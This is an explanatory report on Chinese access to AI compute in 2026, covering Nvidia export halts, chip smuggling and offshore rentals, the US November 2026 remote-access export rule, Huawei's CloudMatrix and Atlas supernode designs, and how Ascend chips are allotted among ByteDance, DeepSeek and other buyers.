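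There are two likely reasons for the halt. First, 600,000 chips were already stuck, so sending more to Hong Kong made little commercial sense. Second, Nvidia was under political pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before the halt, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board reinstated Huang on 23 November but also set up a committee on national security risks and export controls. Kok and colleagues expect little relief for Chinese buyers from his return.

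Chinese companies have also ordered weaker chips that don't need a US export license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. That total is almost fifteen times Nvidia's quarterly sales of licensed chips. Beijing could still hold up delivery of these orders, as it did with the H200s.

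### Smuggling

Smuggling probably brought in about as much compute as legal purchases did. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses the Center for a New American Security's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% range from 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk assumes these were H100s and H200s, since there is little reason to smuggle slower chips, and counts each as about one H100e. Its own simulation for 2025 gives 312,000 H100e. The total rose partly because smugglers could get Nvidia's faster B200, and partly because the American ban on the H20 that April left buyers short of chips for inference.

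One news story can change these estimates a lot. The 2025 figure was 240,000, but it rose by 30% after reports that executives of the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. It's also uncertain how much computing smuggled chips do in practice, because Nvidia won't service them. A few broken machines matter little to a company that runs small models on separate servers, but they can hold up a training run that needs thousands of chips working together.

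Prices on the unofficial market show that demand is well ahead of supply. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200, cost more than 20 million yuan. At 750,000 yuan per H200, buyers would pay about 50% more per unit of arithmetic speed than Huawei charges for the Ascend 950DT, although the server price includes other parts. Actual sale prices may be lower. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university bought two H200 cards in October for 437,350 yuan each.

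Chinese companies can use smuggled chips without bringing them into China. Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. The US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, and Singapore's government has confirmed that it looked into possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

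### Renting chips abroad

American law allowed Chinese companies to rent chips that they couldn't buy. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud isn't an export, because the customer receives no hardware or code. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes these opinions as the reason data centres could serve customers in countries where nobody could ship the chips.

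Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. BIS repeated this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the requirement stayed in force after BIS announced in 2025 that it wouldn't enforce a broader set of rules from the Biden administration. A Chinese company that wanted the newest Nvidia chips in Malaysia therefore had good reason to let someone else own them. ByteDance, for example, uses a cluster in Johor with the American cloud company Oracle.

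The Johor cluster is the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of a million H100e. The estimate also includes Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, rented capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, and an allowance for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

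ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use offshore compute for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong, because the chips that exchange results during training are all in the same place. Only the training data, the instructions and the finished model need to travel between the data centre and China. The reader who mentioned the government speech made this objection, and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The newest Nvidia chips are also more common offshore than in China, so offshore compute is probably better suited to training than any other channel.

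### The American rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November as an interim final rule, which has legal force while the agency collects comments and considers changes. BIS usually writes its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one and directed its release. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed.

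The rule regulates exports of advanced chips but leaves the renting of computing power outside export control. An exporter needs a licence to send these chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of compute to certain customers. These are companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre begins to serve such customers after the chips have arrived, even if its current operator had no part in the original export.

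"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold of 12,000,000 is therefore equal to about 750 H100s or 300 B200s, and Chinese customers would pass it with 38 eight-chip B200 servers. That is far fewer chips than the tens of thousands of accelerators that a leading lab uses to train a model.

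Data centres that share work and data over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several connected sites. A lab could still rent less than 750 H100e from each of many unrelated operators. This might work for inference, because each site can answer users independently, but it would be a very poor way to train a large model.

BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban. It also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. This could matter a lot to ByteDance and Alibaba, which both run such systems. The exception is difficult to apply because the same chips can switch from running a recommender system to training a language model within a day, and operators have to find out what their customers are doing.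 Data centres inside the United States also seem to fall outside the rule, because it covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, whoever the customers are. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption covers only this licence, so an American cloud company could send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without one, but it would still need a licence if the data centre served ByteDance above the threshold.

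The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI accelerator unless they have evidence that it isn't, and BIS has reduced the ways they can show this for these designers' chips. That should make it harder to repeat Huawei's purchase of TSMC wafers through Sophgo.

Under its text, the rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register. Only data centres that were already serving Chinese customers get a 90-day delay. The Associated Press had written on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately, while other early reports mentioned a 90-day delay.

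| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Licence for chips going to data centres above the threshold | From 19 November 2026 |
| Licence for the five countries | From 19 November 2026 |
| Shipments already on their way | 30 days' grace, under certain conditions |
| Public comments | Until 19 January 2027 |
| Licence for existing services above the threshold | By 17 February 2027 |

Existing data centres that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily switch off chips that are already in Malaysia, so it threatens to cut the operator off from new ones. An operator with many customers and plans to expand has a strong reason to comply. One that serves only Chinese companies and has all the chips it wants has less to lose, at least until its equipment becomes obsolete. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing,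 which gives their governments a reason to put pressure on such operators. The rules are therefore a more immediate threat to any plans Chinese firms have to rent more chips than to the million or so H100e they already rent.

### First effects and forecasts

The clearest effects by late November were on new projects. Bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to Kok and colleagues. Benjamin Ho, the Maybank strategist, said that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. The loan would buy at most 12,000 chips at $40,000 each, a small part of the market. But lenders and suppliers reacted within days, before BIS had time to decide many licence applications, which suggests that uncertainty alone can delay data centres.

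Chinese companies have warned that the rule could affect their plans, but they have not announced any cuts. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said on 18 November that having less advanced compute could make a future Hunyuan model take longer to develop, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". The next day Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the company could reduce its long-term target for expanding data centres. Both were speaking to investors, who would expect to hear about such a risk even if the executives thought it was moderate.

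The forecasts are more pessimistic. Ho expects new models to come out much more slowly, with the effect worsening over the following months. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had projected that offshore compute would grow from about one million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That growth of 1.8 million is more than one and a half times what all Chinese chipmakers are expected to produce in 2026, so domestic factories can't replace it in a year. It is also the most compute the rule could deny Chinese firms in 2027, unless they lose access to chips they already rent. How much they lose depends mainly on how many licences BIS grants and how many operators check their customers closely, and there is little evidence on either yet.

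The Chinese government could make up part of the loss by letting in the H200s that are in Hong Kong, which equal about a third of the projected growth. These chips are also suitable for training, and officials had already been willing to approve some imports for that use. Beijing's refusal to admit them made more sense when its companies could rent better chips in Malaysia. Now that this option is in doubt, the refusal hurts Chinese labs more than it did in October, but it also gives them a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips.

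## How a supernode works

A supernode lets labs use a larger share of their existing compute and run models that need more memory and speed than a few weak chips can provide, but it doesn't add to the supply of compute. Supernodes matter more to Chinese labs now that the American rule of November 2026 has made it harder to rent Nvidia chips abroad, leaving the labs more dependent on Huawei's slower chips.

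### Why chips wait for one another

Developers can divide a model among accelerators in several ways, some of which need little communication. In data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and work on different texts. During training, they pool their results once per step. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds some of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) and passes its output to the next group.

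Other methods divide the work inside a layer. Tensor parallelism splits one large matrix multiplication among several chips, which must combine their partial results before any can continue. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token to selected subnetworks, called experts. Expert parallelism places these experts on different chips, so each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its selected experts and back, layer after layer.

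With either of these methods, a group of chips can go only as fast as its slowest member, and the others sit idle in the meantime. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UBEP*, a study by researchers at Nanjing University and Huawei, cite measurements in which this communication takes about 47% of a mixture-of-experts model's running time. The share sets a ceiling on what a better network can achieve:

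maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time spent on communication)

Huawei said at its September conference that network communication takes up more than 40% of training time in large clusters of ordinary eight-chip servers, according to the company's account in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). At 40%, eliminating that time would make training about 1.7 times as fast.

Huawei has given two figures for the gain from its technology in clusters of 100,000 chips. Its conference text cites a simulation in which supernodes of about 4,000 chips raise utilisation (the share of peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model) 2.75-fold. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) reports that another Huawei executive claimed a rise from 20% to 35%, or 1.75-fold. If the whole gain comes from less waiting, communication must have taken at least 43% of the time beforehand for a 1.75-fold gain, and at least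 64% for a 2.75-fold gain. The smaller figure fits Huawei's own estimate better, though it still assumes that almost all the waiting disappears.

Engineers call the fast network inside a group of chips the scale-up network, and the slower one between groups the scale-out network. Scale-out networks typically carry about 50 gigabytes a second per chip, while the scale-up network in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 carries 392. A chip can also read and write another chip's memory directly over a scale-up network, much as it does its own, whereas over a scale-out network it has to exchange messages, which take longer to start.

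An ordinary server connects eight accelerators with a fast scale-up network, and many labs therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism within eight chips. A supernode extends this network to hundreds or thousands of chips. Labs can then use the slower network between supernodes for data and pipeline parallelism, which depend less on fast connections.

### CloudMatrix 384

CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 general-purpose processors. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the company's technical paper, describes a system of 16 racks. Twelve racks each hold 32 accelerators, in servers of eight, and the other four hold only switches, which route data between the servers.

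Each server has seven switch chips on its own board, each with 16 links to the switch racks, for a total of 112 links per server. The 48 servers together have 5,376 links, one for each port on the 112 central switch chips in those racks, which have 48 ports each. The links leaving a server can carry as much data as its eight accelerators can send. Engineers call such a network non-blocking because all 384 accelerators can communicate at full speed at once, whichever servers they are in.

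Zuo and colleagues report that communication between servers has less than 3% lower bandwidth and less than a microsecond more delay than communication within a server. Liu and colleagues found a larger difference in delay, with access to another chip's memory taking 929 nanoseconds through one level of switches and 2,500 through both. Software that treats all 384 chips as equally close will therefore leave some of them waiting for data.

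Copper cables carry such fast signals only about a metre, so Huawei links the racks with optical fibre. The fibre needs modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), lists 6,912 of these modules, or 18 per accelerator. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 fits its 72 GPUs in a single rack, so it can use copper. The table compares the two systems using figures from SemiAnalysis and, for link speed, Epoch AI.

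| Measure | CloudMatrix 384 relative to GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | 5.3 times |
| 16-bit computing speed | 1.7 times |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times |
| Link speed per accelerator | 0.4 times |
| Power | 4.1 times |
| Power per unit of computing speed | 2.5 times |

CloudMatrix has higher totals because it has so many more chips. Patel and colleagues think the extra power it uses is a minor problem in China, which since 2011 has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has. Memory is a more serious problem. CloudMatrix uses about twice as much HBM per unit of computing speed as Nvidia's rack, and HBM limits how many Ascends Huawei can make.

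For a customer who can buy Nvidia's racks, two of them have more computing speed than one CloudMatrix and use half the power. But each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second within its rack and only about 100 to another rack, so CloudMatrix is most useful for work that needs more than 72 chips on one fast network. Nvidia announced a similar system in 2022, with 256 H100s, optical links and two levels of switches, but never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had a stronger reason to accept these drawbacks because its chips are weaker.

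### The Atlas 950 and its bandwidth

CloudMatrix's network is full at 384 accelerators. Each central switch chip has 48 ports and uses one for each of the 48 servers, so adding another server would take bigger switches or a third level of them. Huawei designed the next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for up to 8,192 Ascend 950s and gave it a different network, in which the chips form nested groups:

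- 64 chips in a rack
- 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips
- 8 pods in a full system of 8,192 chips

Epoch AI says Huawei can't make this network non-blocking. Full bandwidth between 8,192 chips would take more levels of switches, each with its own fibre and optical modules. Instead, neighbouring chips get the shortest and strongest connections, while data for distant chips goes through links that many chips share.

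Huawei quotes a bandwidth of 1 terabyte a second per chip, slightly more than the 0.9 terabytes a second per GPU in an Nvidia Blackwell rack, but the figures measure different things. Nvidia's is the speed at which each GPU can send data to the rest of the rack when all of them are sending at once. Huawei's is the injection bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and the data may slow down further along.

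If every chip in a full Atlas 950 sends the same amount of data to every other chip, seven-eighths of the data leaves the sender's pod. If the links between pods could carry 0.25 terabytes a second per chip, each chip could then send about 0.29 terabytes a second in total (0.25 ÷ (7/8)), less than in CloudMatrix 384. A program that kept most of its traffic inside a pod could run several times faster on the same hardware.

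The 0.25 is an illustration, because Huawei hasn't published the real figure. Epoch AI lists two missing measurements: bisection bandwidth, the total capacity of the links between two halves of the system, and pairwise bandwidth, the rate at which two particular chips can exchange data. Without them, outsiders can't tell how well the system would run a program that uses all 8,192 chips.

A large system can be useful without full bandwidth. Google's TPU v4 pod has 4,096 chips, according to *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026), and each links directly to only a few neighbours. Nvidia is also making its systems bigger, though more slowly.

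| System | Chips | Link speed per chip | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | In use |
| Atlas 950 | 1,024 shown, 8,192 planned | 1.0 TB/s | In use, size not stated |
| Ascend 960 supernode | 4,096 | 1.1 TB/s in the 2025 plan | Planned for 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | In use |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Planned for late 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | Planned for 2028 |

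### What Huawei has shipped

Huawei says the Atlas 950 is in commercial use, but there is no good evidence of a system with 8,192 chips. The Atlas 950 it showed at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 had 16 racks and 1,024 chips, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Huawei planned to show the same configuration in Jinan in October.

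Both articles give a maximum of 8,192 chips, but the speed they quote, 2 exaFLOPS (2,000 petaFLOPS) in 4-bit arithmetic, is for 1,024 chips at 2 petaFLOPS each. That is about the speed of two of Nvidia's B300 racks. A full system would reach 16 exaFLOPS, about the speed of 17 such racks.

The Ascend 960 supernode raises the maximum size from 1,024 chips to 4,096, according to *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Huawei had announced much larger systems in September 2025, with 8,192 chips for the Atlas 950 and 15,488 for the Atlas 960. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) still refers to Atlas clusters of 15,488 chips, so Huawei may not have dropped the bigger versions. The Atlas 950s in use today probably have 1,024 chips or fewer.

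Huawei also planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters through its cloud service, in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Given Shilov's report that Huawei has shelved its global chip rollout, the foreign service may be small or late.

CloudMatrix is much better established. Huawei reported more than 750 of the 384-chip systems in commercial use in July and more than 1,000 by September. A thousand systems contain 384,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than a third of the roughly one million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to have built by the end of 2026.

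### Spreading experts over many chips

Mixture-of-experts models are the type best suited to large groups of weak chips. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. Each Ascend 910C has two dies with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and Zuo and colleagues put one expert on each die. They use 320 dies to generate answers: 256 hold the different experts, 32 hold spare copies that help balance the load, and 32 hold copies of a shared expert that every token uses.

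In each layer, a token goes through these steps:

1. The die handling the token works out which eight experts it needs.
2. It sends the token's data, 7,168 numbers, to the dies that hold them. At one byte per number, plus some extra information, each message is 7.5 kilobytes.
3. Each expert processes the tokens it has received from all the other dies.
4. The experts return their results in 14-kilobyte messages, and the original die combines them.

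A 7.5-kilobyte message takes about 20 nanoseconds to cross a link that carries 392 gigabytes a second, but reaching a distant chip takes up to 2,500 nanoseconds. Doubling the link speed would save only about 10 nanoseconds per message. The speed of the exchange depends heavily on how quickly chips can start messages and coordinate, so the Ascend's slower links matter less. Epoch AI makes a similar argument and cites a Huawei figure that 96% of messages in this kind of work are two bytes long. Those messages can't be the token data, but they may be the signals chips use to coordinate.

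Spreading the experts across more dies also makes up for weak chips because each die has fewer parameters to read and less arithmetic to do per token. Many chips with slow memory can together supply data as quickly as a few chips with fast memory.

The network still runs well below its capacity. In a Huawei test with 256 dies, sending tokens to their experts took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on Nvidia H800s connected by an ordinary scale-out network. Returning the results took 149 microseconds, compared with 360 on the H800s. The Huawei dies sent token data at an average of 54 gigabytes a second, a little over a quarter of the roughly 196 that each die's links can carry. The H800s reached 39 gigabytes a second out of a possible 50.

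DeepSeek has served R1 on groups of 144 H800s connected by an ordinary network, so expert parallelism on this scale doesn't require a supernode. Huawei's setup uses groups of 160 accelerators to write answers and groups of 16 to read prompts, and one CloudMatrix has room for two writing groups and four reading groups. R1 would therefore gain little from a network of 8,192 chips, though larger models will need larger groups.

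Zuo and colleagues also argue that bigger supernodes are better because they leave fewer chips idle between jobs. In a simulation based on real usage records, customers' jobs filled over 94% of a 384-chip supernode and less than 91% of a 224-chip one. The gain is modest and can't grow much, because only about 6% of the chips in the 384-chip supernode are idle.

### Software, failures and power

Much of the lost speed comes from software designed for slower networks. The standard Ascend library divides each exchange of tokens into phases, and all the processor cores have to finish one phase before any can start the next. On a network of 50 gigabytes a second, the data took so long to arrive that this hardly mattered. On CloudMatrix, Liu and colleagues found that synchronisation alone can take about 15% of the time. Using 48 cores to send data instead of 24 made almost no difference, because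 the extra cores mostly waited.

Their replacement library starts each piece of work as soon as its data arrives and accounts for the distance between chips when dividing up the work. It made the exchange up to 52% faster, but cut the time to write each token by at most 11% for a model of R1's size. If both figures come from similar conditions, the exchange took about a fifth of the writing time, which limits how much better communication software can speed up answers.

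Hardware failures are a bigger concern in training, where one fault can stop thousands of chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 GPUs, it had 419 interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, according to 陶. Supernodes add thousands of optical modules that can also fail. Supernodes are also hard to assemble, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had manufacturing problems even with its 72-GPU rack.

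Huawei's Ascend 960 supernode will use near-packaged optics, which turn electrical signals into light within a few centimetres of the chip. The company says 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 ordinary modules in a 4,096-chip supernode, save more than 550 kilowatts (about 134 watts per accelerator) and double the time between failures. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules instead, but 48,000 fits the stated capacities better (5,500 × 7.2 terabits a second ≈ 48,000 × 0.8). Huawei also promises 99.8% availability, which would mean about 17 hours of downtime a year. Outsiders can't check these claims until the system ships in 2027.

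Some customers can't house such large systems because their data centres don't have liquid cooling. For them, Huawei sells the air-cooled Atlas 850E, which connects up to 96 chips.

### Other Chinese supernodes

Almost every major Chinese computing vendor showed a supernode at the Shanghai conference in July, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). They included Lenovo and the supercomputer maker Sugon. 陶 also names the telecoms company ZTE and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX.

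Most systems with published sizes are much smaller than the Atlas 950. Alibaba's Panjiu AL128, announced in September 2025, has 128 accelerators in a rack, and Sugon's scaleX640, from November 2025, has 640. Baidu announced systems with 256 and 512 of its Kunlunxin chips for 2026. Sugon's Dawning 8000, exhibited in July, has 100,000 accelerators, but it is a cluster of many smaller groups, so its size isn't comparable with the others.

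A supernode with more chips isn't necessarily better. A 128-chip rack with fast links could serve a mixture-of-experts model better than a 640-chip one whose chips share slow links. Alibaba and Baidu also develop their own models, so they can adapt the hardware and software to the models they run most. Huawei sells to many customers with different models, so its software has to work well for all of them.

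## Who gets the domestic chips and supernodes

Large internet companies and Huawei hold most of the Ascend chips that outsiders can trace to an owner. Start-ups get far fewer, and some have to rent from the internet companies they compete with. DeepSeek's founder has given mainly commercial reasons why Huawei supplied his company with so many fewer chips than the large internet companies. Officials influence which chips Chinese companies buy, but there is little evidence on whether they also decide which customers Huawei supplies first.

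### How chips reach users

Big customers order directly from Huawei, sometimes before a chip is in mass production. Shortly before DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950PRs, and the price rose 20% within weeks, The Information reported. Even 200,000 chips would be more than a quarter of the 750,000 950PRs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. After the release, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent approached Huawei about new orders, according to Reuters, and cloud providers and GPU rental companies rushed to order too.

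The platforms wanted many of these chips to run DeepSeek's own model, V4. Anyone can download V4, and StratNews Global reports that Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds offered it immediately. DeepSeek therefore helped create a rush for Huawei's chips in which it was competing against much larger buyers.

Huawei also keeps chips to use or rent out. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has Ascend chips totalling 81,000 H100e, equivalent to about 105,000 910Cs, and that another building will raise this to 104,000 H100e in late December. The estimate is approximate because it relies partly on satellite images of cooling equipment.

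Huawei's early supernodes went to a small group of customers. 张 (2025) reports in *华为全联接大会* that by September 2025 Huawei had deployed more than 300 CloudMatrix 384 systems for over 20 customers, in industries including the internet, telecoms and manufacturing. That is an average of about 15 systems, or 5,800 accelerators, per customer.

Labs can also get domestic chips without waiting for Huawei to supply them. Alibaba and Baidu design their own, and other companies, such as the Beijing designer Cambricon, sell theirs. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) puts Cambricon's 2025 shipments at 142,000 accelerators. Different makers' chips are hard to combine in one training run, but a lab can use a mixture for inference and experiments and save its Huawei Ascends for training.

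Smaller users can rent from public computing centres or the clouds of state-owned telecom operators. One recent example is a 10,000-chip Ascend cluster in Shenzhen, which Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) mentions, based on Bloomberg reporting. The cluster provides at most about 8,000 H100e, well short of what a leading lab needs.

The largest known installation may belong to ByteDance. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia run by the data centre company VNET has about 160,000 Ascend 910C chips (123,000 H100e), and describes ByteDance as their possible owner and user. The table's H100e figures for Meituan, Zhipu and Shenzhen are rough because the exact chips are uncertain.

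| Owner or user | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (possibly) | About 160,000 910Cs | 123,000 | Operating |
| Huawei | 910Bs and 910Cs | 81,000 | Operating |
| Meituan, a food-delivery company | Over 50,000, probably like the 910B | About 18,000 | Used to train its LongCat 2.0 model |
| Zhipu | Over 50,000 Chinese chips | 18,000–39,000 if Ascends | Switched on by August 2026 |
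| DeepSeek | About 16,000 Ascend 950s | 8,000 | Allotted by Huawei |
| Shenzhen cluster | 10,000 Ascends | 4,000–8,000 | Launched |
| DeepSeek | At least 160,000 950DTs | 80,000 | Planned |

### Queues and prices

Older and newer Ascend chips were both scarce by the autumn. The 910C had sold out in China by 28 August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Maybank strategist Benjamin Ho told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the newest chips, and that SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies, is running at 98% of capacity.

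Bloomberg's sources expected memory shortages to limit 950DT production this year to the low hundreds of thousands, according to Channel Insider. Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 is in the same range. Demand is also moving from Nvidia to Huawei. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to the advisory firm Hutong Research, and Bloomberg reports a projection that Huawei will have about half of it by the end of 2026.

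Huawei's terms vary by customer. The size of its summer price increase for the 950DT depended on the contract, according to China Economic Review, and Stan's report suggests that some buyers of the planned 960DT will have to supply their own memory. Both practices probably favour the platforms, which can place large orders and have more experience of buying components. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the memory maker CXMT, and Tencent has a long-term deal with it, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. These contracts may be mostly for ordinary server memory, but they give both companies a direct relationship with the main Chinese maker of the part Huawei lacks.

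The platforms' reported Ascend orders are for 2026. The best public indication of demand in 2027 is Epoch AI's projection that the VNET campus will grow to 388,000 H100e by the third quarter. If ByteDance is the user, it would need another 265,000 H100e for this site alone, equal to 30% of Huawei's expected 2026 output.

Huawei is limiting sales abroad because it can't meet demand at home, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites Reuters. It may still be exporting some chips. In *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, Wang (2026) reported in September that Malaysia was considering the 910C for a $494 million project but hadn't chosen a supplier. Even if Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at the price of a 950DT, it would get about 13,000, less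 than 1% of Huawei's output for the year. Exports are therefore a minor reason for the shortage in China.

### DeepSeek's 16,000 chips

DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, which closed in late May 2026. Before it closed, founder Liang Wenfeng answered investors' questions for about four hours in an online meeting, and a transcript spread on the Chinese internet in July. The financial website Gelonghui published it in full as *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, noting that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. The meeting probably took place in May, since Liang dates the last model release to the end of April and expects the next at the end of June.

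The transcript is probably genuine in substance. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026) reports on minutes seen by the Chinese news service Yicai, and several figures match those in the transcript. DeepSeek also paused a follow-on funding round in July, and Liang was reportedly frustrated that the discussion had become public. But Bloomberg (2026) hadn't verified the posts, and the Yicai minutes may come from the same leak. The transcript also breaks off in places and contains obvious transcription errors, so its main figures are more reliable than the wording of any one sentence.

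Liang said that Huawei lacked production capacity and had given DeepSeek about 16,000 cards, while the big internet companies might get between 100,000 and 200,000. He didn't make clear whether he meant each company or all of them together, but he later said DeepSeek's share was an order of magnitude smaller than a big platform's, which suggests that he meant each. The VNET campus has about 160,000 chips, so a single platform could plausibly have that many.

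He explained that Huawei could supply only that many and that the chips weren't cheap. He said the big internet companies wanted more chips and needed them more, whereas DeepSeek could buy some "non-compliant" cards (不合规的卡). He didn't explain the term, but he presumably meant foreign chips that American rules keep out of China or that Chinese officials discourage. He also said almost all the machines DeepSeek expected over the next few months were Nvidia's.

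By this account, DeepSeek received few Huawei chips partly because it had other options. Liang said it bought the 950s mainly to help Huawei improve their software. He counted the 16,000 chips as about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series, enough to train DeepSeek's current generation of models but not the next. The conversion is reasonable, since 16,000 Ascend 950s are about 8,000 H100-equivalents and 4,000 B200s are about 10,000.

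Huawei hasn't given its account, and a customer may not know why its supplier favours others. Huawei has its own commercial reasons to put the platforms first. They can place orders ten times as large, and their clouds introduce Ascend chips to many developers who will never buy one.

DeepSeek seems to have been able to serve its users despite its small allotment. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascends running mostly V4 Flash, the lighter version of V4, could process 11–17 trillion tokens a day, including prompts. They put demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3–10 trillion. The demand estimate leaves out the free chatbot, and the heavier V4 Pro needs several times as much compute per token. DeepSeek said V4 Pro's price could fall significantly in the second half of 2026, once Huawei's 950 supernodes "ship at scale", so the shortage was already affecting what customers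 paid.

By September DeepSeek wanted ten times as many. Bloomberg reported that it planned to put at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed the plan, and the size of the order creates two problems:

- **Supply.** The order is half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei might need more than a year to fill it.
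- **Cost.** At 250,000 yuan each, the chips would cost 40 billion yuan, about four-fifths of what DeepSeek raised in May.

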